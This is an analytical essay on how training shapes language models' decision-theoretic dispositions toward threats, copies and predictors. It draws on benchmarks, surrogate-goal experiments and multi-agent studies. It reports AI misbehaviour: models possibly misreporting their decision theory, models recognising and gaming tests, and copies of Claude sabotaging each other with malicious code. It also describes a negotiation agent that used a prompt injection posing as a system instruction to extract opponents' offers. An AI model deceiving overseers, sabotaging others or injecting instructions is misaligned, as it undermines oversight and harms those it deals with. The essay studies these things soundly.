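Most companies have not published any effort to train their models' views on decision theory, but the models have views anyway. DTBench is the most systematic record of them. The research institute Epoch AI describes it as a set of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence of how similar agents behave. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research created it, and Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

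The set has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. The capability questions have correct answers that a model can work out whichever theory it prefers, and random guessing scores 40 per cent on them. The attitude questions come from the Kimi experiment, have no correct answers and do not count towards the score.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, answers 98 per cent of the 407 capability questions correctly. The trained version of Kimi K2.6 scored just under 90 per cent. A model can therefore understand Newcomb-like problems well and still move from one decision theory to another after a short training run.

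On the attitude questions, stronger models have so far favoured CDT less. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each named FDT in all 100 samples. This looks odd if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT, as the theory predicts and the Kimi run confirmed. One of DTBench's developers, replying to comments on the post, took the trend as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much relevant multi-agent training. A commenter suggested a more worrying possibility, that models do follow CDT and training gives them a reason to misreport it. The DTBench scores fit either explanation because they measure only what models endorse.

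Informal surveys have found results similar to DTBench's. For *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), a blogger asked nine models from seven companies whether they would one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem. All nine chose one box, although a Mistral model first declined to answer and chose only when pressed.

The unanimity is hard to attribute to academic philosophy. In a 2020 survey, 31 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39 per cent towards two-boxing. Among specialists in decision theory, the figures were 20 and 73 per cent. LessWrong is a likelier source, since its users favoured one-boxing by 63 per cent to 7 in 2013 and have written a great deal about the problem. Yet none of the nine models' answers cited FDT, the theory most closely associated with the site, and some explicitly favoured EDT. Another possible explanation, raised in the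 survey of the models, is that companies imitate one another's models, so that a slight bias in one spreads to the rest.

In an informal test in early 2026, seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes unless the predictor's accuracy exceeds 99.95 per cent. Only the DeepSeek and Kimi models switched to two boxes. Grok calculated roughly these figures and still took one box.

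The models that didn't switch may have assumed a nearly perfect predictor. They may also have learned that one-boxing is the right answer to this famous puzzle without learning the calculation that makes it right.

### Why a stated view may not predict conduct

Newcomb's problem appears in so much text that a model can recognise it by name and repeat a familiar answer. A better test is whether the model gives the matching answer to a problem with the same structure in a different form. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot tests in which models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box. The Kimi researchers also chose their 32 prompts so that Kimi's rate of cooperation varied between them before training, even though every prompt described a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. This evidence suggests that Kimi had no single disposition in twin prisoner's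 dilemmas, since its tendency to cooperate depended on the story and the payoffs.

Models may also have a motive to misstate their views. If a predictor relies partly on what an agent says, the agent earns the most by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. A model could learn to do this without deliberately planning it. If graders reward it for sounding cooperative in conversation, while the payoffs in games against its copies reward defection, it could learn both behaviours, and nothing in its training would force what it says to match what it does.

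The difference between saying and doing can be slight for a chatbot, which acts only by writing answers, but it is much larger for an agent that can move money. A model that writes an essay about refusing ransoms produces a text like many others in its pretraining data. When the same model manages a firm's accounts and finds a ransom demand among 300 invoices, it has to decide whether to approve a payment, and much of its training on ordinary office work has rewarded it for approving payments that prevent losses.

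Models can't easily answer this by introspection either. The Kimi researchers point out that even people find it hard to say how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors. A developer can run the model a thousand times on a realistic case and count its choices, but has to write the case first.

### Surrogate goals: a lesson designed for threats

The most developed attempt to deliberately add missing cases to training concerns threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threateners target something harmless. The idea dates from 2017, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests it on language models.

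Suppose Bob's agent makes business decisions for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless the agent gives up a local market. Bob makes his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

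Suppose the market is worth $60 to Bob, the advertisements would cost him $200, and his agent gives in 70 per cent of the time. The surrogate goal reduces his average loss from $102 (0.7 × $60 + 0.3 × $200) to $42, which comes entirely from giving in. Either way, Alice gets the market 70 per cent of the time and otherwise spends her $100.

This is why the approach avoids some of the problems with a policy of refusal. It doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it, and nobody has to judge whether she would have threatened a firmer target. But Alice has as much reason to threaten as before, and an agent that gives in too readily will keep giving in.

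The method also depends on Alice believing that the agent cares about the burnt money as much as about the advertisements. Even then, because the agent treats both threats equally, she is indifferent between them and might still make the original, harmful threat. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to that threat. But if Alice knows nothing about surrogate goals and makes the original threat, Bob has altered his agent's response to it, perhaps for the worse.

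#### Four ways to implement them

The researchers tested four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals, with examples that distinguish surrogate threats from ordinary threats and from requests that are not threats.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers record how the model answers an ordinary threat and train it to give the same answer to the surrogate version. If it gives in to the advertisements 70 per cent of the time, it should learn to give in to the burning of money 70 per cent of the time.
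- **Three separate steps.** One call to the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second call rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat. A third call, which sees only the rewritten version, decides what to do.
- **Three steps with a specialist translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

Separating the steps matters because a model that can see the surrogate threat may work out that burning money would not hurt its owner and refuse for that reason. The third step is just the agent's ordinary response, so it will match that response exactly if the first two steps work perfectly.

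The test set contained 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method were about equally good at matching the responses to the two threats, and both did far better than a simple prompt.

#### Side effects

Bob wants the agent to care about burning money only when somebody uses it as a threat. The researchers therefore added to each scenario a threat to do something that would harm neither the original goal nor the surrogate one. They also wrote cases where the agent could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat, and ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.

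The three-step method had the fewest side effects. When its first step detects no surrogate threat, the model handles the message exactly as it would have before. Simple prompts and fine-tuning had strong undesirable effects on some models and tests, but not all.

Fine-tuning on threats changed behaviour in cases that did not involve threats, just as training on market stalls changed Kimi's views about predictors. A developer who relies on transfer to teach good behaviour in unforeseen cases will have trouble preventing unintended changes as well. The three-step method avoids this problem by not changing the model's weights, at least when it uses no specialist translator. But the protection then comes from the surrounding software. It covers only the threats that the first step recognises, and a copy of the model running without the software has no surrogate goal.

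The fine-tuning method has the advantage of needing no outcome data. The training target was the model's own response to an equivalent threat, so the researchers could write 101 scenarios without knowing whether giving in was wise or waiting for real extortion attempts. However, GPT-3.5, which they used for all the fine-tuning, was already several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

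### When the model recognises the exercise

Training on synthetic cases teaches the right behaviour only if the model treats them like real ones. The Kimi researchers kept decision-theory terms out of their prompts, but Kimi still reliably recognised the set-up. In the market-stall example, it said that such puzzles often aim to elicit cooperation with a copy, and gave this as one of its reasons to hold the price. When asked about the LessWrong survey, it speculated that the question came from a benchmark and tried to work out which answer the tester expected.

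A model that reasons like this may only be learning how to answer test questions. Its training score would improve, but its response to a real extortionist, whose demand wouldn't look like a puzzle, might not change. The prompts in the Kimi experiment were also unrealistic in a way that is hard to fix. Each one stated that the other player had the same weights, because otherwise the model could not know that it was facing a copy. Outside a test, an agent negotiating with another firm's agent may have to guess whether the two share weights.

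The test questions in that experiment also looked artificial, so the transfer from prompts to benchmark gives little evidence about whether training on the prompts would change behaviour in ordinary work. A more informative experiment would train a model on obvious puzzles and then test it on a similar choice that comes up unannounced halfway through a long task. Developers could also hide staged cases in realistic work during training, although a capable model may learn to spot those too.

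One commenter asked what would happen if the researchers told Kimi how they had trained it. Kimi might regard the training as an illegitimate influence on its preferences and move back towards its earlier view. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this. If it worked, the same method could reverse a developer's deliberate corrections.

### Choosing the answer to train towards

Even a perfectly realistic case needs a reward, and experts disagree about what to reward. Choosing between CDT and EDT wouldn't settle the question, because EDT can recommend either act in the Kimi game. The model can treat a single choice as evidence only to the extent that it is unsure how often it cooperates.

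The table gives the value of each act according to EDT for the payoffs of +2, +1, 0 and −1:

| What the model believes about its own rate of cooperating | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 100 per cent, equally likely | 1 | 0 |
| Extreme rates more likely than middling ones (a standard U-shaped distribution) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every rate equally likely | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Exactly 50 per cent | 0 | 1 |

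In the third row, for example, a model that finds itself cooperating should give its copy a two-thirds chance of cooperating too, so cooperating is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A developer who wanted an EDT model would have to reward cooperation in the first row and defection in the last two, even though the game looks the same. Measuring a model's behaviour and telling it the result could change the right answer.

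Some commenters sympathetic to FDT thought it would probably recommend defecting in the Kimi experiment. Another participant described the contest as zero-sum. Training reinforces an answer only if it beats its group's average, so one answer gains at the others' expense, whatever rewards the prompt describes.

The Kimi researchers suggest that a developer could avoid settling these disputes by training a model to follow the policy it would selfishly want every instance in its position to follow. When a lone defector gets a payoff of 2, the best shared policy is to always cooperate. A model that follows the rule then cooperates in every answer, so the training method has no defectors to reinforce.

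The rule causes problems when defecting against a cooperator pays more. With a payoff of 4, the group's average is 3*q* − 2*q*², which is highest when each instance cooperates 75 per cent of the time. To follow this policy, the model has to choose at random, cooperating at that rate. If it can't do this reliably, training reinforces the defections and the model's reasoning becomes increasingly distorted until it always defects. The same problem arises in the half of the original prompts where the payoff was 10, for which the best rate is 56 per cent. The researchers think it would be dangerous to teach a model to randomise in its reasoning, and suggest giving it an external source of random numbers instead.

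Developers can also change the game. According to a reader's comment on a Redwood Research post, copies would not learn to behave according to CDT if the trainer fixed their randomness so that both always made the same choice. Each copy would then earn +1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. But a model trained this way would learn to act as if copies always make the same choice, which is not true of copies that sample their words independently.

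Another approach is to let the model defect in training but keep the defection from spreading to other situations. In this form of "inoculation prompting", the developer instructs the model to reason according to CDT during training, hoping it will attribute its behaviour to the instruction and stop when the instruction is removed. This may backfire, because the instruction makes the model defect more often, so training reinforces more defection, and some of it may still spread. The researchers propose testing such measures in a contest in which one team tries to instil sympathy for CDT through realistic training and another tries to prevent it.

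Companies have commercial reasons to work on part of this, since agents that sabotage their own copies are bad products. One participant in the discussion of the post thought that these incentives would only lead to the kind of agent that a CDT agent would build as its successor. Such an agent would cooperate with its copies and refuse many threats, but it would have no reason to help agents that nobody can observe or affect. Another participant doubted that training would stop exactly there. Rewarding cooperation between copies would probably strengthen whichever theories in the model's pretraining text recommend it, mainly EDT, FDT and UDT. That would be the reverse of the Kimi result, and it would give the model a view about unobservable agents that its developers had never considered.

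## Acausal dealings, and whether reasoning can replace feedback

A model may finish training with a firm view about agents it can never observe. Feedback on threats and predictors is sparse or biased, but the model will never get any feedback on this view. Only its own reasoning could correct a bad disposition towards such agents, and the argument under examination assumes that reasoning will not do so.

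### From similar agents to distant ones

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld argues that people and AI systems may have reason to help agents they will never meet. He starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players each receive a letter and reply C or D without consulting one another. Replying C adds $2 to each of the other 19 players' payoffs, while replying D adds $5 to the player's own. Hofstadter explains in the letter that he chose the players because they think alike about such strange problems.

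Each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D than by replying C, so followers of CDT reply D. A follower of EDT treats her reply as evidence about the others' replies. If replying C raises the probability she assigns to each of them replying C by Δ, she expects to gain $38 × Δ from their replies and lose $5 from her own, so she replies C when Δ exceeds about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called cooperation between similar reasoners "superrationality". When he tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 of them defected.

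Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters on Earth, where the other players are few, seldom very similar, and usually able to influence one another. Ordinary causal reasons to cooperate matter more in such dealings. He extends the game to distant agents in four steps:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of intelligent agents beyond the region we can observe.
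2. Some of them think about this kind of decision as we do, so our choice is evidence about theirs.
3. Some have different goals from ours and care about what happens in places they cannot reach, including here.
4. Each can sometimes do a lot for another's goals at little cost to its own.

In his example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering by 1 unit or do 100 units of good by the standards of agents who care about other things, such as art. Somewhere else, an art lover whose world is already full of art could relieve a lot of suffering just as easily.

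Suppose there are a billion such agents, half devoted to reducing suffering and half to art. Each can produce 1 unit for its own goal or 100 units for the other. Each goal receives 500 million units if all the agents work on their own goal, and 50 billion if they all work on the other.

The agents do not have to be close copies. Suppose one suffering reducer's choice to help is evidence that every other agent is only 1 percentage point more likely to help. She should then expect about 10 million more helpers. Half are art lovers, who add 500 million units of suffering reduction. The other half are suffering reducers, who each stop adding 1 unit, for a loss of 5 million. She gives up 1 unit for an expected gain of about 495 million. With these numbers, helping is worthwhile if the correlation exceeds about one in 50 billion.

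An equally tiny negative correlation would make helping harmful. Oesterheld considers this unlikely, because learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise anyone's estimate of how many others do. He adds that a large group cannot consist mostly of opposites, since if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike. This limits how negative the average correlation over all pairs can be, but an agent could still be negatively correlated with the particular strangers who could help it.

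### Why no outcome can ever settle the matter

Nobody can measure the correlation in this example or count the distant helpers. A grader can see what helping takes away from the assigned task, however, because a system that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for the goals of unseen agents has 1 per cent less for that task. A grader who scores the task will, if anything, train the system to stop helping. Comparing whole policies could reveal the benefit of refusing ransoms, but it does not help here, because each policy's total reward would include the loss from helping, while any benefit would arise somewhere the developer cannot look.

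Oesterheld describes a planet where feedback would favor cooperation. The planet regularly produces near-copies of its inhabitants, who play games like Hofstadter's, and those who earn more leave more copies. Agents that cooperate with their copies would spread, because each member of a group of 20 earns $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. This works only because the winnings go to the same population that selection acts on, whereas distant agents do not affect how many copies of a model a company runs.

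If an agent could observe the distant agents, the observation would change the problem. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a player is on her way to post her reply when a postal worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice is then no longer evidence about theirs, so a follower of EDT defects, because she will get $7 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If the postal worker tells every player something similar, they may all defect for this reason. A follower of UDT who would have committed to cooperating before hearing the news still cooperates.

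People seem to respond in a similar way to learning what the other side chose. In prisoner's dilemma experiments that Oesterheld cites, players defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other side had defected, 84 per cent when they knew it had cooperated, and 63 per cent when they did not know. Oesterheld suggests that some players may have treated their own choice as evidence about the other's, though the standard explanation is that they were irrational.

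Even a complete record of what everyone did would not settle the dispute between the decision theories. Suppose a player cooperates with an exact copy of herself and wins. A follower of CDT will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so she would have won more by defecting. The disagreement is about what would have happened if she had defected, which nobody can observe.

### Whether there is an error to correct

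A sceptic can reply that this removes the problem, because if no possible observation would show that an agent had handled a distant stranger badly, it is unclear what there is to correct.

A follower of CDT can accept most of this. Her choice cannot affect the distant agents' choices, so she loses nothing by refusing to help. If she does help, the loss to her own goals occurs here, where a grader may well see it. On this view, feedback is therefore available, and training that discourages such gifts is working correctly.

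A follower of EDT can reply that outcomes nobody observes still happen. A person who leaves money to a badly run charity has made a mistake even though she will not live to see it. Likewise, the suffering reducer who keeps her 1 unit should expect the world to contain 495 million fewer units of what she wants. The analogy is imperfect, because a bequest causes its result and other people can check it. Whether a distant agent helped is a fact, but she can only estimate by reasoning how its choice correlated with hers.

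Under FDT or UDT, refusing can be an error, but only if the distant agent's choice depends on the same decision procedure or on a model of it. There is no agreed way to establish this for two agents as different as a language model and an unknown alien.

Someone unsure which theory is right could still act on the one with more at stake. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* cites such an argument, the "evidentialist wager". If the suffering reducer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that EDT is right, helping has an expected gain of 0.01 × 495 million, or about 5 million units, and she gives up 1 unit. A chance of one in a million would still give an expected gain of 495 units.

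Many people distrust reasoning in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward determines the choice. Oesterheld replies that his case is different because, with so many nearly independent agents, some of them will almost certainly help, even if each is only slightly more likely to do so. This is a good answer to doubts about weak correlations, but not to doubts about EDT itself. EDT is either right or wrong for all the agents at once, so having more of them can't make up for its being wrong.

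The Foundation suggests that it may be even more important for advanced AI systems to handle these problems correctly than to have the right goals, because they could affect so many distant agents. It also acknowledges basic gaps in the theory, including how to define dependence between agents and how anyone could learn what distant agents are like. Thomas Larsen helped to fund the work on acausal safety that Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen proposed on Manifund, but he thought it might make no progress and was unsure whether progress would be good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on the idea says this research is not currently one of the organisation's priorities.

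### Could a system repair itself?

An intelligent system may not need feedback if it can notice a flaw in its decision-making and rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein take this objection seriously because choosing a way of making decisions is itself a decision. They agree that a system following CDT would improve itself, but argue that it would fix only part of the flaw.

They describe a CDT agent that will face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, in four stages:

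1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

At stage 1, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because this will cause both future copies to cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1. If it misses this chance, the copies will not make the change at stage 3 and both will defect, because each reasons that rewriting itself has no effect on the other. The agent wants the same thing at both stages, but by stage 3 it can no longer influence its copy.

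More generally, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at noon will adopt the rule of always doing what it would have committed to at noon. Researchers call the resulting agent "son-of-CDT". In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined it at one o'clock, because its commitment at noon influenced her prediction, but it takes both if she examined it at eleven.

Language models usually reach stage 2 before they can reflect, so a deployed copy that thinks about decision theory is already at stage 3. If it leans towards CDT, it has no reason to start cooperating with existing copies unless they can see its commitment and respond to it. But if it can influence how developers train later models, it has a reason to want those models to cooperate with their own copies.

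No matter when the system rewrites itself, distant agents are not copies of it, so son-of-CDT gives them nothing. Oesterheld allows one exception, for a CDT agent that accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, the universe constantly splits into branches that contain near-copies of everyone, so the agent has reason to commit to cooperating with the near-copies that branch off later.

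### Retro Blackmail

If someone obtained a system's code before it rewrote itself, they can exploit the remaining gap. Soares and Fallenstein show this with Retro Blackmail, which uses the same virus, demand and losses as Counterfactual Blackmail but changes the order of events:

1. The researcher obtains the system's original source code.
2. The system learns of this and has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay.
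3. From the original code, the researcher works out whether the system will take that chance. She releases the virus only if she is confident that it will pay.
4. If she releases the virus, the system either pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

A system that will rewrite itself at stage 2 never sees the virus. Soares and Fallenstein regard rewriting as clearly the better choice, but a CDT system will not make it. The researcher bases her prediction on the original code, which the rewrite cannot change. From the system's point of view, the possible losses are as follows:

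| | Researcher predicts a rewrite | Researcher predicts no rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | $0 | $150 million |
| Do not rewrite | $0 | $100 million |

The rewrite never saves money in this table and may cost an extra $50 million. The system therefore declines it, the researcher predicts this and releases the virus, and the system pays $100 million. If the system is certain that the researcher has predicted no rewrite, it might even pay up to $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the change, because that plus the ransom costs $149 million, which is less than $150 million.

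Rewriting itself earlier would not help the system, because the researcher has its original code, which was fixed before the system existed. So a CDT system would decline the change even on its first day. Only the developers can act early enough, by writing a system that refuses, and any prediction from its original code will reflect that refusal.

Retraining a language model to refuse to pay can make things worse, though, if somebody has already stolen its weights. The thief cannot foresee the retraining from the old weights, so she will release the virus expecting the model to pay, as the old one would have. The retrained model will refuse and lose $150 million.

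A follower of FDT or UDT accepts the rewrite. It treats its choice as settling what the original code does wherever anyone runs or predicts it, so it compares accepting the rewrite and facing no virus with refusing it and facing the virus. Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing a whole policy is not enough, since a version of CDT that does so solves Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it ignores the link between its choice and the prediction.

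Some causal decision theorists do not see this as a defect. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and Joyce accept that it can be rational to use one rule when planning for future problems and another in problems already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should recommend its own use, so if following a theory means abandoning it at the first opportunity, they take that as evidence that the theory is wrong.

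### How much the gap matters

Retro Blackmail requires an extortionist who has the system's original code, can predict how the system will rewrite itself, and threatens only if she expects payment. If such extortionists are rare, a CDT system that can commit in advance will avoid most of the trouble.

DiGiovanni goes further and doubts that there is any clear pressure towards non-causal theories. A CDT agent already has a causal reason to make commitments that others can see. For example, two programs that can read each other's code can each commit to cooperate if the other's code is identical, so they don't need FDT to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

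A reader objected that a CDT agent with enough commitments of this kind would end up behaving as FDT or UDT recommends, so competition would favour those theories. The case under discussion was Counterfactual Mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a CDT agent will make the commitment if it can still influence her prediction.

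DiGiovanni replied that this does not carry over to an agent that never had the chance to commit and finds itself facing a request for $100. Paying would only make it poorer. A follower of UDT would pay anyway, but DiGiovanni expects competition to select against such behaviour when it leaves the agent worse off. He compares the CDT agent to a person who keeps strict moral rules because doing so has good consequences, and who still judges things by their consequences.

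If he is right, competition and self-interest can teach a system to resist threats from people who can see its commitments, but will not teach it to help agents it can neither affect nor observe. Whether that is a failure depends on which decision theory is correct.

Some sceptics also expect a self-modifying system to solve the problem before anyone extorts it, and think preventing AI systems from seizing power is much more urgent. Their expectation could well be right for a system that can edit its own weights and has time to think. However, a developer may let a model manage a firm's accounts long before letting it rewrite itself. A model with fixed weights can work out that it should commit to refusing and still be unable to make the commitment binding. It might have to ask its developer to make it binding, and the developer might not agree.

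The reader who had argued with DiGiovanni over Counterfactual Mugging also asked him why people should work on these problems, since advanced AI systems would be better at solving them. DiGiovanni answered that the first capable systems may still be bad at bargaining when each side hurries to commit before it knows the other's position, because skill at other tasks does not guarantee skill at this one. People might also build bad commitments into early systems, and it takes time to make good commitments credible. He is not confident that there is a single right answer for AI systems to find, at least in time for the decisions that matter.

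### Reflection that corrects and reflection that entrenches

In their Manifund proposal, Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen argue that more intelligence need not lead to a better decision theory. They describe CDT, or at least son-of-CDT, as self-consistent, so an agent inclined towards it can get stuck. This is consistent with Soares and Fallenstein's finding that a CDT agent would rewrite itself, because the agent replaces CDT once, with son-of-CDT, and then stops. It judges any further change by what the change would cause, as seen from the moment of the first rewrite, so a change that would help only in problems that began before then always looks useless or harmful.

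An agent is reflectively stable if, by its own way of thinking, it would be unacceptable to think differently. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an AI system that wants only to make paperclips, which is stable because it will only build other systems that want the same thing. Stability therefore shows that an agent approves of itself, which a bad agent can do as easily as a good one. Followers of FDT also approve of FDT, so if FDT persisted in a system, that would not show that FDT is right either.

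To test for entrenchment, developers could train versions of a model to lean towards CDT, EDT and FDT, let each think about decision theory at length, and compare the views they end up with. If each version stays close to its starting view, reflection is mostly serving to justify the original disposition. If they converge, the arguments probably have some effect. Convergence would still be weak evidence that the shared view is correct, because all the versions would have learned from the same pretraining text. They might also be responding to cues, like the trained version of Kimi, which went back to calling cooperation rational when a question mentioned LessWrong.

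Retro Blackmail offers a more specific test. Developers could ask the model whether it would accept a change that made it refuse blackmail, both before and after somebody had copied its code. If it accepts the change before the copying but not after, it has fixed only what CDT counts as a fault. Developers would then have to check its behaviour in a realistic case, since a model that can explain the right answer may not act on it.

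It also matters who approves the change. If the system alone decides, it will apply the standard that is in doubt. A developer who wants a system that refuses ransoms can judge the change by that aim, whatever the system thinks of the reasons. This works for extortion because developers can at least say what they want and simulate a demand. For dealings with distant agents, they would first have to decide what they want without any evidence of what works. At a minimum, DiGiovanni proposes instructing AI systems to be cautious about such problems and to consult people before making decisions on them. He adds that those people will need to understand the problems well enough to answer.

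## Repeated deployment among many agents

The argument's first premise is that training rarely includes situations in which the decision theories recommend different acts. Critics can reply that such situations are rare for people but common for AI systems. Companies run thousands of copies of the same system, outsiders can inspect and predict those copies, and the copies increasingly bargain with one another. On this view, a widely used system will face threats, copies of itself and predictors every day, its developers will see the bad results, and each version will handle such cases better than the last.

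### Why the cases may be common

Even if only one query in 10 million contains a threat, a system that answers a billion queries a day will receive about 36,500 threats a year.

Twins are also more common among programs than among people. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that copying software is normal, so different people may use copies or near-copies of one agent to act for them. A landlord and a tenant might each ask the same model to negotiate their lease. The agents would have different instructions but the same weights, so each one's choices would be evidence about the other's.

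Predicting an AI's behaviour doesn't require exotic technology. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, programmers predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them. A company makes a similar prediction when it tests a model in staged scenarios and releases it only if it behaves well. An extortionist who has stolen a model's weights can also predict its response to a demand by trying the demand on a copy many times before sending it.

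Copies also behave alike without being asked to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same model, that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent sent requests about 30 times a second to get its own jobs through, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma among many copies, and its outcome was easy to observe.

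The critics are therefore right that many of these cases will be common for deployed AI systems. We do not yet know whether meeting them often pushes a system towards the behaviour its developers want.

### What happened when agents met

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The resulting 451 agents conducted 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, leases and employment contracts. A language model rated each agent's instructions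 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing its own interests).

Warm agents earned less from each deal but more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more from each deal but caused more negotiations to fail. One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. GlobeNewswire reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much.

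This supports the critics, because bullying agents reached fewer deals. A developer who scored only completed deals would overrate dominance, just as a grader who scores only the episodes with a ransom demand will overrate paying. Vaccaro and colleagues could avoid this error because they also had records of the failed negotiations. However, participants chose how warm to make their agents, so other features of their instructions may explain part of the difference. The agents also risked nothing worse than losing a deal, so the competition is better evidence about hard bargaining than about extortion.

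Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction. The message told them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. This trick made it one of the strongest agents at claiming value. A negotiator who can extract an opponent's final offer can learn the most it can demand without stealing the opponent's weights.

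Anthropic studied a harsher conflict, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

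The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful cases, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

The truces do not show which decision theory the models follow, because each agent could see what the others did and respond, which gave even a CDT agent reason to make peace. Anthropic also found that its most capable models often locked their rivals out before negotiating. That is tolerable if the agents can undo the damage an hour later, but a truce would not help if the first hostile act were irreversible.

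Anthropic also had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They defected even though they had the similarity that makes EDT and FDT recommend cooperation and the repeated contact that gives followers of CDT a reason to cooperate.

### A threat that comes back

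Repetition helps most when the same threatener returns. Suppose a threatener makes the $100 million demand from Counterfactual Blackmail, backed by a threat of $150 million in harm. If the target pays, the threatener returns in every later round. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat and then gives up for good. Refusing costs the target $50 million more today but saves it $100 million in every later round.

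Let *d* be the discount factor, which is the weight the target gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 if the target prefers to have money sooner or if there may be no next round. Refusing is better when

100(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = 100*d*/(1 − *d*) > 50,

which means when *d* exceeds 1/3. At *d* = 0.5, the later savings are worth $100 million today, so the target should refuse. At *d* = 0.2 they are worth $25 million, so it should pay. A follower of CDT accepts this calculation because refusing causes the later demands to stop.

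For a demand *D* backed by a harm *H*, the threshold is 1 − *D*/*H*. If *d* is the chance of another round, refusing is better when a target that always pays can expect more than *H*/*D* demands, counting the present one. For the $100 million demand, that is more than 1.5 demands. For a $10,000 demand backed by $1 million of damage, it is more than 100, so small demands remain hard to refuse.

Deterrence may also be imperfect. If a target that has refused still faces the threat in 20 per cent of later rounds, and refuses each time, it saves an average of only $70 million a round, and the threshold for *d* rises to about 0.42. If it faces the threat in half of later rounds, the threshold is 0.67.

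Whether training teaches a model to refuse depends on where each episode ends. Suppose a threatener makes a second demand only if the target pays the first. If one episode can include both demands, a target that pays both loses $200 million and one that refuses the first loses $150 million, so training favours refusing the first. If the developer scores each demand as a separate episode, a target that pays loses $100 million and one that refuses loses $150 million, so training favours paying, even though the threatener behaves the same way.

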